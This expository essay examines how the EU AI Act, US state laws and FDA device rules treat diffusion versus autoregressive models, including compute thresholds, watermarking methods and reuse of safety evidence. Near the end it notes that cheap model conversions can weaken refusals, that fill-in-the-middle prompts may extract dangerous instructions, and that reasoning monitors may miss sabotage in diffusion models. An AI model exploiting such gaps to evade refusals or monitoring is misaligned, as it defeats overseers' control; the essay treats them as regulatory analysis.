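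Training repeatedly on the same data widens the difference, because D in the formula counts a token each time the model trains on it. In one experiment with scarce data, the best diffusion model used about 29 times the computation of the best autoregressive model. If that ratio held for large commercial models, which nobody has shown, an autoregressive model trained with 5 × 10²³ operations would correspond to a diffusion model trained with 1.45 × 10²⁵. The Act would presume systemic risk only for the diffusion model, even if it performed only slightly better.

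Training compute also excludes the computation a model does when someone uses it. A developer can often improve an answer by letting an autoregressive model write out more reasoning, or by giving a diffusion model more passes over the text. This makes the product more capable without changing the training compute figure that triggers the presumption.

### Modified and converted models

Many diffusion language models began as autoregressive ones, so providers need to know whether converting a model creates a new one under the Act. It apparently doesn't if the original provider does the conversion, because the European Commission treats everything that provider does after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Google's DiffusionGemma could therefore count as the same model as Gemma 4 under the Act, even though they generate text differently.

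Under the Commission's indicative test, another company that converts a model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the model with 70 billion weights, a third is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train it on about 5 trillion tokens. Google's conversion needed less than a tenth as many tokens as the original's training. Another company that needed a similar share would probably stay below a third of the compute, and so would not become the provider.

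The one-third rule is a proxy for whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A conversion that uses little compute could leave the model's knowledge intact but weaken its refusal of harmful requests. The rule seems too lenient here, because the original provider may not know about the conversion and the company that converted the model would have no duty to assess the risk.

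The total also depends on how a developer reuses an older model. If the developer starts from the old model's weights, the Commission adds the compute that produced them. If the developer instead trains a new network to imitate the old model's answers (distillation), the compute behind the old model doesn't count. The developer must still include the compute used to generate those answers, unless they are publicly available, but this is usually much less than the old model's compute. Two diffusion language models with similar abilities could therefore have very different official totals.

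### What the Commission has said about agents

The AI Act has no category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission takes the view that the existing definitions are enough. An agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will itself be an AI system, so the rules for both can apply. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

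Autonomy and tool use can still affect how the Commission classifies the underlying model. They can determine whether it designates a model below 10²⁵ operations as having systemic risk. A model of any architecture can have these features.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that an agent's provider should start by listing the agent's actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, rather than by classifying its architecture. This advice fits the AI Act well, since the list would reveal a high-risk use that a description of the model would miss. The paper also concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

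More guidance may follow. At a meeting on 16 November 2026, members of the EU AI Act's advisory forum discussed AI agents as a possible topic for their work, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Four systems under the Act

A text-to-image diffusion model trained with 3 × 10²³ operations passes both parts of the indicative test, and the Commission considers that such models can serve a wide range of tasks, so it is probably a general-purpose model without systemic risk. The industry seems to expect this, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose models, lists the image-model developers Black Forest Labs and Bria AI as signatories. An autoregressive image generator trained with the same compute would get the same classification. A product built on either model must mark its pictures as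 AI-generated, but it isn't high-risk if people use it to illustrate birthday cards.

LLaDA is a harder case because its training compute is close to the threshold. It has 8 billion weights, and its developers trained it on 2.3 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.1 × 10²³ operations. The range of tasks it can do is therefore a better guide, and that range suggests it is a general-purpose model. But the duties begin only when someone supplies a model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and a university group that publishes a model for research may not be doing so. A company that sold access to a similar model in the EU would have the duties. The model would still be far below the level at which systemic risk is presumed, which is about 90 times LLaDA's compute.

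The Commission excludes a music generator that turns a prompt and lyrics into a song from the general-purpose AI category if music is all it can do, whether or not it uses diffusion. The model is excluded even though it meets the indicative test, because sung lyrics count as speech and it used 10²⁴ training operations. Treating image generators differently is debatable, since a music generator can produce advertising jingles, film scores and lullabies, much as an image generator can produce logos, diagrams and portraits.

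A company whose model makes only music would not have to publish the summary of training data that the AI Act requires for general-purpose models, which is awkward for songwriters. The Munich court extended its theory of memorisation to Suno's music generator, but a finding under copyright law doesn't change a model's category under the AI Act.

The last system is an agent that a company builds on another developer's model. If the company adds only instructions, tools and a loop, it has used no training compute, so the original developer remains the provider of the model. The company is the provider of the agent. If it designs the agent to read job applications and reject candidates, the agent is a high-risk system, and the duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027. An agent designed to order groceries probably isn't high-risk.

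A customer can change a system's classification without changing the model. If an employer takes an agent sold for scheduling meetings and uses it to choose whom to hire, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system.

### Definitions in the United States

California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on the most powerful models, defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training, including later fine-tuning, uses more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The law places more duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

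None of this depends on autoregression, so a diffusion language model would qualify at the same amount of compute. An image generator is a harder case, because "generality of output" could mean many kinds of picture or many kinds of content. The EU guidelines settle this by naming text-to-image models, while the Californian definition leaves it open.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a definition that also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but required the compute to have cost more than $100 million. The definition included models distilled from such a model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The original bill named distillation as a specific technique. Distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability with a small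 fraction of the compute, so a compute threshold alone would miss the distilled model.

A finding under one of these laws can serve as evidence under another. A developer that concedes in California that it used more than 10²⁶ operations will have trouble telling the European Commission that it used fewer than 10²⁵, since the European count also includes most of that work. The reverse does not follow, because a model can pass the European threshold and still be far below the Californian one.

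President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was more specific about design. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that was trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision, had at least tens of billions of parameters, worked in many contexts, and performed well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The parameter count was the weakest part of that definition. The European guidelines give the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10²² operations to train. Another model has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10²³ operations, because its developer used far more text. Ranking the two by parameter count would reverse their order by training compute, and neither is close to "tens of billions". A developer could also stay below such a limit by training a smaller model for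 longer.

The order's interim reporting rule took better account of training data. It set the general threshold at 10²⁶ operations but used 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, because the same amount of compute can be much more dangerous with some kinds of data.

### A medicines rule that names generative AI

Some industry-specific rules refer directly to a model's design. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft AI annex to its manufacturing standards for medicines. The draft permits machine-learning models in critical steps, such as checks that patient safety depends on, only if they stop learning after release and always give the same output for the same input. It excludes generative AI and large language models by name from those steps, and requires a qualified person to check their output in less critical work.

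The drafters had good reason for this, since a factory validates its equipment by testing it and then relying on it to behave the same way afterward. If an inspection model could accept a cracked vial on one run and reject it on the next, a single successful test would prove little.

But the exclusion is somewhat broader than the reason for it. A developer can remove nearly all the randomness from an autoregressive or diffusion model, but the draft would still exclude the model because it is generative. The drafters may want to keep the exclusion anyway, since a consistent generative model can be consistently wrong, but they would have to defend it on other grounds.

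### Should laws refer to technical design?

The main argument for design-based triggers is that a company can check them early. It knows how many operations it plans to use before training starts, while the model's capabilities may be unclear even after release. Testers can miss an ability by using the wrong prompt. A company that wants to avoid a rule also has a reason to test badly, and weak testing is harder to detect than a data centre.

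Naming a technique can also keep a rule narrow. If lawmakers worry about distillation, a clause on distillation burdens fewer companies than a lower compute threshold for everyone. In some cases the design itself causes the problem, as when an AI system in a medicine factory gives variable answers. A rule based only on use would then have to ban all AI from the task or trust each factory to notice the danger.

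The main argument against rules that depend on how a model works is that designs change faster than statutes, which is also a familiar argument for technology-neutral law. If a 2023 statute had defined generative AI as software that predicts the next word, it would not have covered diffusion language models, which can write the same essay or phishing email. A company whose model fit the definition would have duties that an equally risky competitor did not.

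Use-based rules depend on someone knowing how a model will be used, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee everything its customers will do with it. This is why the EU added rules for models to the AI Act, which the Commission had first proposed for AI systems and their uses.

A reference to a model's design seems easier to justify in guidelines or in a presumption that companies can rebut than in a fixed statutory definition, because mistakes are easier to correct. If a technical number only requires a company to notify a regulator and present evidence, the company can correct a mistake with some paperwork. The presumption at 10²⁵ operations works roughly this way, though the duties continue while the Commission considers the company's arguments. If the number conclusively determines who is regulated, correcting a mistake requires amending the law.

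## Can one marking rule work for every kind of generator?

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that AI made or altered it. The article mentions no architecture, and the duty applies whether or not the underlying model counts as general-purpose. But some of the main marking methods intervene in the generation process, which differs between architectures.

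### What the rule requires

A provider's marking method must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The article allows for the limits of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain these terms, and DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) summarises them. A method is effective if it lets people distinguish AI content, and reliable if it works accurately across everything the system produces. It is robust if its marks survive both ordinary alterations and deliberate attacks, and interoperable if others can detect the marks whichever company made them. The guidelines exclude source code from the duty, and also an agent's intermediate reasoning if no human is meant to see it.

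The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, published on EUR-Lex, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, and that period has now ended. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how providers can comply. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate in July. Signing it does not conclusively prove compliance.

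Under the code, audio, images and video need two layers of marking: digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, which is a signal within the content itself. The same goes for text inside a file such as a PDF. Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer, can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens needs no watermark, because current methods can't mark it with even basic reliability.

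### How to watermark text

The best-known text watermark, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, was designed for autoregressive models. For each new token, the software does the following:

1. It combines a secret key with the preceding token to compute a number that looks random.
2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. A different preceding token would give a different split.
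3. It adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's score for every green token, then draws the next token as usual.

With δ = 2, the odds of a green token rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Suppose "dismissed" and "rejected" each have a probability of 50%, and only "dismissed" is green. The watermark raises the probability of "dismissed" to 88%. But if "York" has a 99.9% probability of following "New", its probability stays above 99% even when it is red. The watermark therefore works best where several tokens are plausible.

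The detector needs the key but not the model. It recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens. Kim, An and Han (2026), in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands*, give the usual test statistic, where n is the number of tokens, k the number of green ones and γ the green share of the vocabulary:

z = (k − γn) / √(γ(1 − γ)n)

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. If the detector counts 130:

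z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

A score this high would occur by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 texts. The same share of green tokens is much weaker evidence in a shorter text. With 26 green tokens out of 40, z is only 1.9, which would occur by chance in a few of every 100 texts. In a longer text, with 520 out of 800, z is about 8.5.

### How to watermark a picture

A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture, so a provider can hide a mark in the noise. Tree-Ring, a 2023 method by Yuxin Wen and colleagues, writes a secret pattern of rings into the frequencies of the starting noise, and the model then removes the noise as usual. To check a picture, the detector approximately reverses this process to estimate the starting noise, then measures how closely it matches the pattern. Unlike the text detector, this detector needs a diffusion model as well as the key.

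An autoregressive image generator has no starting noise to mark. It produces tokens, so the watermarking method for text could be applied to it, but the detector would first have to turn the finished picture back into tokens. Nikola Jovanović and colleagues found in 2025 that many tokens came back different, which effectively erased the watermark. To fix this, they had to retrain the software that converts between tokens and pixels. So a watermark that works for an autoregressive text model won't necessarily work for an autoregressive image model.

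Image providers can avoid the problem by marking the picture after the model has finished, using software that makes tiny changes to the pixels. This works however the model produced the picture, and the code allows it. Marking finished plain text is harder because a reader may notice changes to the words or characters. Architecture therefore matters most for plain text, the only medium where the code relies on a watermark alone.

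### Text that the model doesn't write in order

The green list depends on the preceding token, which a diffusion language model may not have chosen yet. Take the sentence "The judge dismissed the copyright claim" again. The model fills in "The" and "claim" first, then "judge" and the second "the", and finally "dismissed" and "copyright". When it chooses "claim", the position before it is blank, so the software can't compute a green list. The second "the" has the same problem. The software can mark "judge", "dismissed" and "copyright", because the word before each of them is already in place.

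Kim and colleagues measured how often this happens in LLaDA, using the two preceding tokens as context. In its default order, LLaDA chose 39% of tokens while part of that context was still blank. If 39% of the 200 tokens in the earlier example went unmarked, the expected number of green tokens would fall from 130 to about 118, and z from 4.2 to about 2.6. The detector can't exclude the unmarked tokens, because the finished text doesn't show the order in which the model chose the tokens.

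Image watermarks don't solve the problem either. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) points out that image watermarks built into the generation process need continuous values, while text consists of separate tokens. LLaDA also starts with only blanks, so its starting point can't carry a hidden pattern.

Gloaguen and colleagues adapted the green-list method in two ways. First, when the preceding token is still blank, the software uses the model's predictions for it. If the model gives "copyright" a 70% probability there, and "claim" is green after "copyright" but red after the alternatives, then "claim" gets 70% of the usual boost. Second, the software also favours tokens that make the next token green. When it later chooses between "dismissed" and "rejected", for example, it favours whichever makes the following "the" green. The detector is the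 same as for autoregressive models, which should make it easier to build one detection service for both kinds of model.

Other researchers have changed different parts of the method:

- Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *DMark*, also predict the missing context, and use the tokens on both sides.
- *LR-DWM* (2026) favours tokens that satisfy a constraint from the left neighbour and another from the right.
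- *dgMARK* (2026) puts the watermark in the order in which the model fills the blanks, which isn't possible in left-to-right writing.
- Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter (2026), in *TIDEmark*, mark a block of tokens jointly, which takes advantage of parallel generation.

There are also two simpler solutions. A provider could use a single green list for every position, so the order of generation wouldn't matter. But Gloaguen and colleagues warn that such a watermark is easier to forge or remove, and that its false-positive rate is uncontrolled. Or the provider could make the diffusion model write from left to right, as *dgMARK* did when it tested the original method for comparison, but that gives up much of the speed that customers buy these models for.

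### Detection rates and quality

Gloaguen and colleagues tested their adapted watermark on answers to 600 prompts, setting the detector to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake. The detector caught 99% of the marked answers from both LLaDA and Dream. With a simpler version that marked only tokens whose preceding token was already in place, it caught 63% of LLaDA's answers and 49% of Dream's. An answer of about 50 tokens with the adapted watermark was as easy to detect as one of about 350 tokens with the simpler version.

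They describe the effect on quality as minimal, which seems a little generous. LLaDA's score from a language model judge fell from 8.95 to 8.43 out of 10, and its average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 59.4% to 56.0%, or to 53.7% with a different choice of context. Dream's accuracy barely changed when the context was the preceding token. After Anthropic explained how it would mark Claude's text, *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reported that experts reject claims that watermarking degrades AI writing. Even if the experts are right about Claude, a company with a diffusion model would still have to measure the effect on its own product.

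Later results suggest that much of the loss is avoidable. Kim and colleagues compared three watermarks on LLaDA, using the same prompts and another language model as judge:

| Watermark | Strength (δ) | Detected at 1% false positives | Quality score out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 9.12 |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | 2 | 51.3% | 9.13 |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | 4 | 96.0% | 8.62 |
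| Kim and colleagues | 2 | 69.5% | 9.29 |
| Kim and colleagues | 4 | 96.2% | 9.32 |
| *dgMARK* (greedy version) | – | 92.7% | 9.07 |

Most of the difference in quality at δ = 4 came from repetition. The older method rewards the model for repeating a green pair of tokens, although the detector counts each distinct pair only once. Kim and colleagues removed that reward and trained a small network to predict how each choice would affect the neighbouring blanks.

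The tests also show that a detection rate depends on how the model runs. At δ = 4, the older watermark was detected in 99% of LLaDA's answers in the original experiment, where the model filled blanks in random order. The rate was 96% in the later experiment, which used LLaDA's default order. The default order produces more predictable text, which is harder to watermark. Answer lengths also differed, so the order may not explain the whole gap.

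A false-positive rate of 1% is too high for many uses. If a university checked 100,000 essays that students had written themselves, the detector would wrongly flag about 1,000. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% reduces the newer watermark's detection rate from 69.5% to 44.0% at δ = 2, although it is still 92.7% at δ = 4. Because the results can mislead, the code lets providers restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators and fact-checkers.

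Editing also weakens a text watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues could still reliably detect theirs in texts of about 300 tokens after randomly changing up to 30% of the text. Paraphrasing and translation weakened it more, though longer texts retained more of the signal. Insertions and deletions especially affect methods that depend on a token's position, because they shift everything that follows. *SAC-Copula* (2026) partly corrects for these shifts, but detection at low false-positive rates still got worse as they accumulated.

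LLaDA and Dream normally keep a token once they have chosen it, while DiffusionGemma can still replace it until the block is complete. A 99% watermark detection rate for LLaDA is some evidence that DiffusionGemma can be watermarked, but not that the same software would work. A result for Gemma 4, the autoregressive model DiffusionGemma came from, would be even weaker evidence.

The code allows a company that builds on another developer's model to rely on that developer's watermark tests. This makes sense if the company uses the model as supplied. If it changes how many passes the model makes or the order in which the model fills in its output, the company should repeat the tests, since the watermark depends on both.

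### Metadata and provenance records

Metadata avoids these difficulties because software attaches it to the finished file. A common format, the manifest developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), can record what made a file and any later edits. The software computes a short digest of the content and signs the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether the content has changed since. The procedure is the same for a diffusion picture, an autoregressive picture and a photograph.

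A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a watermark score, but it is stored in metadata, which a file can easily lose. A screenshot creates a new file without the old record, and some websites discard metadata when they process an upload. People can use the signature to detect changes to a record that is still there, but not the removal of the whole record. The code requires signatories to preserve existing metadata where feasible. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that they must also forbid users from deliberately stripping it, though the code states that signatories can't guarantee users will comply. The second layer, the watermark, is partly for files that have lost their metadata.

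Both layers are harder to implement for models that people run on their own computers. The code notes that local software may be unable to keep a signing key secret. The software that draws the tokens normally adds the green-list watermark, so someone who downloads only the weights doesn't get it. DLA Piper reports that the guidelines still apply the marking duty to open-source AI systems.

Providers can also keep a log of their outputs and compare a disputed text with it. This works for any architecture, but storing what users received creates privacy risks. Under the code, logging is optional and can't satisfy the duty on its own.

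None of these methods can prove that a person made something, because AI-generated text can also lack a mark. The text may be too short to carry one, older than the rule, or from a provider that ignored the rule.

### Can architecture excuse a weak watermark?

A provider might argue that the wording "as far as this is technically feasible" permits a weaker watermark for diffusion language models, and in early 2025 that would have been reasonable. In September 2025, Gloaguen and colleagues published what they described as the first watermark designed for such models. The published methods now make it hard to claim that marking longer answers is impossible, although laboratory tests on two research models don't prove that marking works in every commercial product.

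Under the article, regulators must consider the limits of "various types of content", but it doesn't list types of model. Readers have the same interest in knowing that AI wrote a news summary however the model generated it. On that reading, the provider of a diffusion model should meet the standard that is achievable for text in general, even if it has to use a slower setting. The provider could answer that the article also mentions cost, and that making the model write from left to right would remove its main commercial advantage, speed. That answer will weaken as specialised watermarks improve, because a provider can use them without slowing the model.

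## When may safety evidence for one model stand in for another?

Developers often release several versions of a model in a year, and repeating every safety test on each is slow and expensive. Some regulators have therefore written formal criteria for when evidence about an old product may be used for a new one. The EU has such criteria for the most capable AI models, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used its own for medical devices since 1976. Neither set of criteria excludes a new product solely because its architecture has changed.

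### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice that covers models with systemic risk. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models. Companies that sign the code can show that they comply with the AI Act by following it. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories of the whole code, while xAI signed only this chapter.

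Before releasing a model, a signatory to the code has to identify its risks, test it, decide whether each risk is acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office. It normally also has to bring in outside evaluators. The code relaxes some of these duties if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one, called the "safe reference model". The comparison covers one risk at a time, so a model can qualify for relaxed duties on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons.

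The older model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
2. The company knows enough about the model, including relevant details of its architecture, its capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its safeguards.
3. There is no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

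The new model must then meet three of its own:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on short, up-to-date benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The company may disregard a minor increase that adds no material risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially higher, and has no other good reason to think it is higher.

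Under the last condition, a new architecture matters if the company can foresee that it will change what the model can do, what it tends to do or how well its safeguards work. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a plain-language summary by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, paraphrases the condition as "no known architectural or behavioural differences" that would increase the risk. The code's own wording is narrower and doesn't mention architecture.

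The word "known" leaves a gap, since a company that hasn't looked for differences won't know of any. The code partly closes it by requiring a safety margin for uncertainty, including measurement error. That error can be large. Suppose two models each answer 62% of 400 virology questions correctly. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the usual 95% margin for the difference between them is almost 7 percentage points:

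1.96 × √(2 × 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.067

The new model could therefore be noticeably better at virology despite the tie. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 18,000 questions, or somewhat fewer if the company compares the answers question by question.

### What the company no longer has to do

The main exemption is that a company whose new model qualifies may skip independent external evaluation for the risk in question. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) links the evaluation requirement to old worries about companies "grading their own homework". The company also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to study that risk after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also stop updating its report every six months, which the code otherwise requires for its most capable models, and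 it doesn't have to publish a summary of the report.

The company still has to assess the model and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office, so the code mainly waives outside checks. That seems an odd way to save effort, because a company has an interest in concluding that its two models are alike, and an outside evaluator would be the most likely to disagree.

If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or complete everything it skipped.

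In practice, a company will usually have to choose one of its own models as the reference. Under the code, a company counts as knowing enough about its own models. It counts as knowing enough about another developer's model only if it has all the information it would need for a full risk assessment, including the weights. Few developers would give that to a competitor. Downloadable weights may not be enough, because the developer may have kept its training data and test results private. If these rules applied to Gemma 4, Google could easily use it as the reference for DiffusionGemma, but another company that converted Gemma 4 to diffusion would find that harder.

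Evidence of harm carries over between companies more easily than evidence of safety. A serious incident involving a "similar model" can oblige a company to update its own report, and the company may have to judge the similarity from public information alone. This difference is reasonable because mistaken reassurance can leave a dangerous model without outside testing, which is worse than the unnecessary review that follows a mistaken warning.

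The code uses a simpler comparison for security. A company doesn't have to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. Architecture doesn't matter here, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

### Substantial equivalence at the FDA

A company has more to gain from passing the FDA's test, because it can then sell its product. FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains that a new device starts in Class III, the strictest of three classes, which typically requires full premarket approval. The maker can avoid this by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The new device then joins the predicate's class and has to meet the same requirements. The maker can't sell it until the FDA agrees that the two are substantially equivalent.

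Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, describes the comparison, which comes down to these questions:

1. Does the new device have the same intended use as the predicate?
2. If its technology differs, does the difference raise different questions of safety or effectiveness?
3. If it doesn't, is the new device at least as safe and effective?

Suppose a program flags brain scans that may show bleeding, and its maker replaces one kind of neural network with another. The FDA still needs to know how many bleeds the program misses and how often it raises a false alarm. The maker can measure both by running the old and new programs on the same scans. If the new program also wrote a report in its own words, the FDA would have to ask whether it invents findings. That question didn't arise for the old program, so the maker would probably need a different predicate (the device a new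 one is compared with) or a different route to market.

Two devices can be equivalent without being identical. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors To Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018) explains how the agency compares benefits and risks when the intended use is the same but the technology differs.

A new medical device can often rely on safety evidence from an earlier device, its predicate, even if the two use different AI models. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a review of products for intensive care, lists different AI models among the small differences typical between a device and its predicate. In the review, three products differed more from their predicates, which were intended for different conditions, body parts or types of image.

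### AI devices with predicates that don't use AI

In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), Muehlematter and colleagues traced AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021 back to their predicates, the earlier devices to which they were found substantially equivalent. More than a third of the AI devices had an immediate predicate that did not use AI.

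The proportion was similar in 2024. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, counted 141 different main predicates for that year's AI devices, of which 50 (35%) were not on the FDA's list of AI devices.

Comparing an AI program with ordinary software can make sense. If the AI program outlines tumours that doctors used to outline by hand with the older software, the FDA can check whether the outlines are equally accurate. But the older software provides no evidence about failures typical of AI, such as a drop in accuracy on images from a scanner missing from the training data.

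Muehlematter and colleagues found that in chains of comparisons, the task the AI performs often changed from one device to the next, especially in radiology. Accuracy could also decline over a long chain. If the studies are too small to detect a difference of two missed bleeds in every 100, each new program could miss two more than its predicate and still appear equivalent. After five such steps, the latest program could miss ten more in every 100 than the first.

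The EU code seems to prevent such chains. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full risk assessment. A model that used the exemptions has skipped parts of that assessment, so it presumably can't serve as the reference for the next model, although this isn't explicit in the code.

FDA clearance also provides little evidence about how two current products compare. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI that analyses plaque in the heart's arteries, points out that clearance certifies that a device is equivalent to its predicate, not that it is comparable to other devices on the market. Two programs could each match their own predicate and still give different measurements for the same patient.

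### Changes the FDA approves in advance

A maker that expects to update its AI can submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan specifies the intended changes and how the maker will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make those changes without a new application.

A plan to retrain the same network on more scans fits this procedure well, but a plan to replace it with any other network that scores equally well probably doesn't, because the FDA couldn't tell in advance what might go wrong. A maker that planned to switch to a particular diffusion model would have a better chance, since it could describe that model and propose tests for it.

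Few makers have used these plans so far. Almarie and colleagues found them in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The consultancy Innolitics counted two such plans among 24 AI software products cleared in March 2026 (*March 2026*, 2026).

### How developers reuse their own results

AI developers were already reusing safety results under their own policies. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, its policy required a comprehensive assessment only for a model that was "notably more capable" than the last one it had comprehensively assessed. The trigger was either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines training computation with improvements in method, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.1 met neither condition relative to Claude Opus 4, but chose to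 run a smaller set of tests anyway. OpenAI had gone further in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the usual report on a model's safety tests, because it didn't consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model.

Neither of Anthropic's triggers referred to architecture. A conversion to diffusion that took as few resources as Google's conversion of Gemma 4 could therefore have set off neither, even though it changes how the model writes every answer.

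Developers can also reuse a finding that a model may be dangerous. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, does this for biological weapons. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had each decided, as a precaution, that their model might be able to help non-experts make such weapons. Under the sample policy, a company presumes the same about any model with similar scores on related benchmarks, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study, shows otherwise. The comparison requires only the scores, so a company can compare its model with a competitor's. If the presumption is wrong, the company has added unnecessary safeguards.

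### A diffusion model with the same scores

Suppose a company sells a chatbot built on an autoregressive model that has systemic risk and has passed the full EU assessment. The company replaces it with a diffusion language model that is several times faster and gets the same benchmark scores.

Under the EU code, the company first has to consider whether the new model creates a different route to harm. A user could give it the beginning and end of a dangerous set of instructions and ask it to fill in the middle, a task that suits a diffusion model particularly well. The code also lists rapid inference as a possible source of risk, since a model that writes five times as fast can produce five times as many phishing emails in an hour. The company would have to decide whether these are materially different scenarios or variants of ones it has already assessed.

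The equal scores count towards the second condition only if the company tested both models properly. If it tests the diffusion model with few passes over the text but also sells a slower, more accurate setting, the scores will understate what customers can do with the model.

Whether the new model meets the third condition depends on why the old one was acceptable. For example, if the old model couldn't give much help with biological weapons even with its safeguards switched off, equal scores on good biology benchmarks are strong evidence that the new model can't either, and the order in which it writes its words hardly matters. But if the old model had the knowledge and refused to share it, the scores provide no evidence that the new model will also refuse. The usual refusal training assumes a fixed order of writing, so the company can foresee a difference and should test the new model's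 refusals against determined attackers.

Evidence that a monitor works on one model also needs checking before it is applied to another. METR's sample framework relies partly on software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage, and it advises developers to avoid scaling up architectures whose reasoning nobody can monitor. A diffusion language model can write out its reasoning as text, but it may finalize its answer before filling in the steps. A monitor that worked on another model might therefore miss signs of sabotage in this one.

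The company couldn't hide the switch from the AI Office, because its report must describe the new model's architecture and how the model differs from the company's other models.

To apply the FDA's test, suppose the company had instead sold the old model as a medical device that reads radiologists' reports and writes short alerts for emergency doctors. When the company switches to diffusion, the intended use stays the same but the technology changes. The new model might fill in "left" and "lung" in the same pass when the report describes the right lung. The old model could make that mistake too, for other reasons, so the FDA might decide that the basic question is still how often the alerts are wrong. The company could then run both models on the same few thousand reports. Equal scores on general benchmarks, such as law exams and mathematics problems, would be little evidence that the alerts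 name the correct lung.

| | EU code | FDA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides whether the models are similar enough? | The company, which must justify its decision to the AI Office | The FDA, before the product goes on sale |
| When does a new architecture prevent reuse? | When it foreseeably makes the risk materially higher or creates a materially different scenario | When it raises different questions of safety or effectiveness |
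| What are equal benchmark scores worth? | They can satisfy one of the conditions for the new model | Little, unless the benchmark measures the medical task |
| What does the company gain? | Fewer outside checks | Permission to sell |

The diffusion model would probably pass the FDA's test if it did well on the radiology reports. Under the EU code, the company could make a good case for reusing the old model's safety evidence for risks that the old model was too weak to create. For risks that were limited by refusals or monitoring, it would first need new evidence about those safeguards.

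### Should companies test every version in full?

The practical argument for reusing safety evidence is strong. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days of testing for most risks and methods. A company that released a new variant every month and fully tested each one for the four risks the code specifies (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation) would keep four teams busy all year. Much of that work might go into variants with a friendlier tone or a minor bug fix. Qualified outside evaluators are also so scarce that the code makes an exception for companies that search for them and can't find any. Requiring the full process for every change would also delay changes that make a model safer.

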